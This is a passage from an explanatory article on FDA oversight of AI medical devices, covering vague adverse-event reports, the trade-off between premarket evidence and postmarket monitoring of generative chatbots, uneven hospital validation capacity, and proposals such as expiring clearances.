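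Adverse-event reports are often too vague to show whether AI contributed to a problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Ren and colleagues found at least one FDA report or European safety notice for only 77 of the 903 devices in their study. For 18 of those 77, at least one entry was coded as having insufficient information, and makers had recalled nine of those 18 devices.

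Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had problems with how people used them, which was the most common type of problem. Tests on stored records cannot reveal such problems.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. The answer depends on how well monitoring works. Arnold & Porter list the methods under consideration: repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. The agency is also asking how to divide this work among makers, hospitals, clinicians and professional societies.

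The case for monitoring after release is strongest for changes that no study before release could catch. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's language model may not know when that firm alters the model. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that companies rerun a fixed test every night, which could reveal such a change within a day. A fixed test would not detect that patients had begun asking different questions, so the company would also need to review real conversations.

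That review can be slow to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and doctors check 200 random conversations a month. They have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first month, and need about 15 months for a 95% chance. If patients hold 100,000 conversations a month, about 1,500 will have included dangerous advice by then. Checking 3,000 conversations with actors before release would have given the same chance of finding the problem without exposing a patient, if the actors asked realistic questions. Software could screen every real conversation, but someone would have to show that it catches dangerous answers.

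The law may also not require further checks when a system's performance drifts. Lenz explains that the FDA's quality rules require new verification after release when a company changes the design, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. She suggests that the agency may have to update those rules.

Monitoring also depends on hospitals, which hold the records of what happened to patients. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* (Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf, 2025) argued that repeated local monitoring should be central to regulating health AI. Robert Califf, who then led the FDA, had also said publicly that he doubted any US health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

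Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have made these checks. In a federal analysis of the 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring it after installation. These percentages don't measure how thorough the checks were, and a hospital that looked at its alerts once could give much the same answer as one that tests them every month.

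The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of resources at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, 24x7 reported. Device makers could not do the monitoring alone, because they need hospitals' records to measure how patients fare. The hospitals least able to analyse those records may also struggle to supply them. If so, the data would come mainly from large, wealthy hospitals, and failures elsewhere would go unnoticed.

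The exchange is therefore reasonable for a device whose errors are minor, quickly visible and easy to reverse, such as one that drafts letters for a doctor to check, but not for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This would at least make the promise of monitoring enforceable, since a company that can sell its product indefinitely has little reason to pay for a study that might end its sales.
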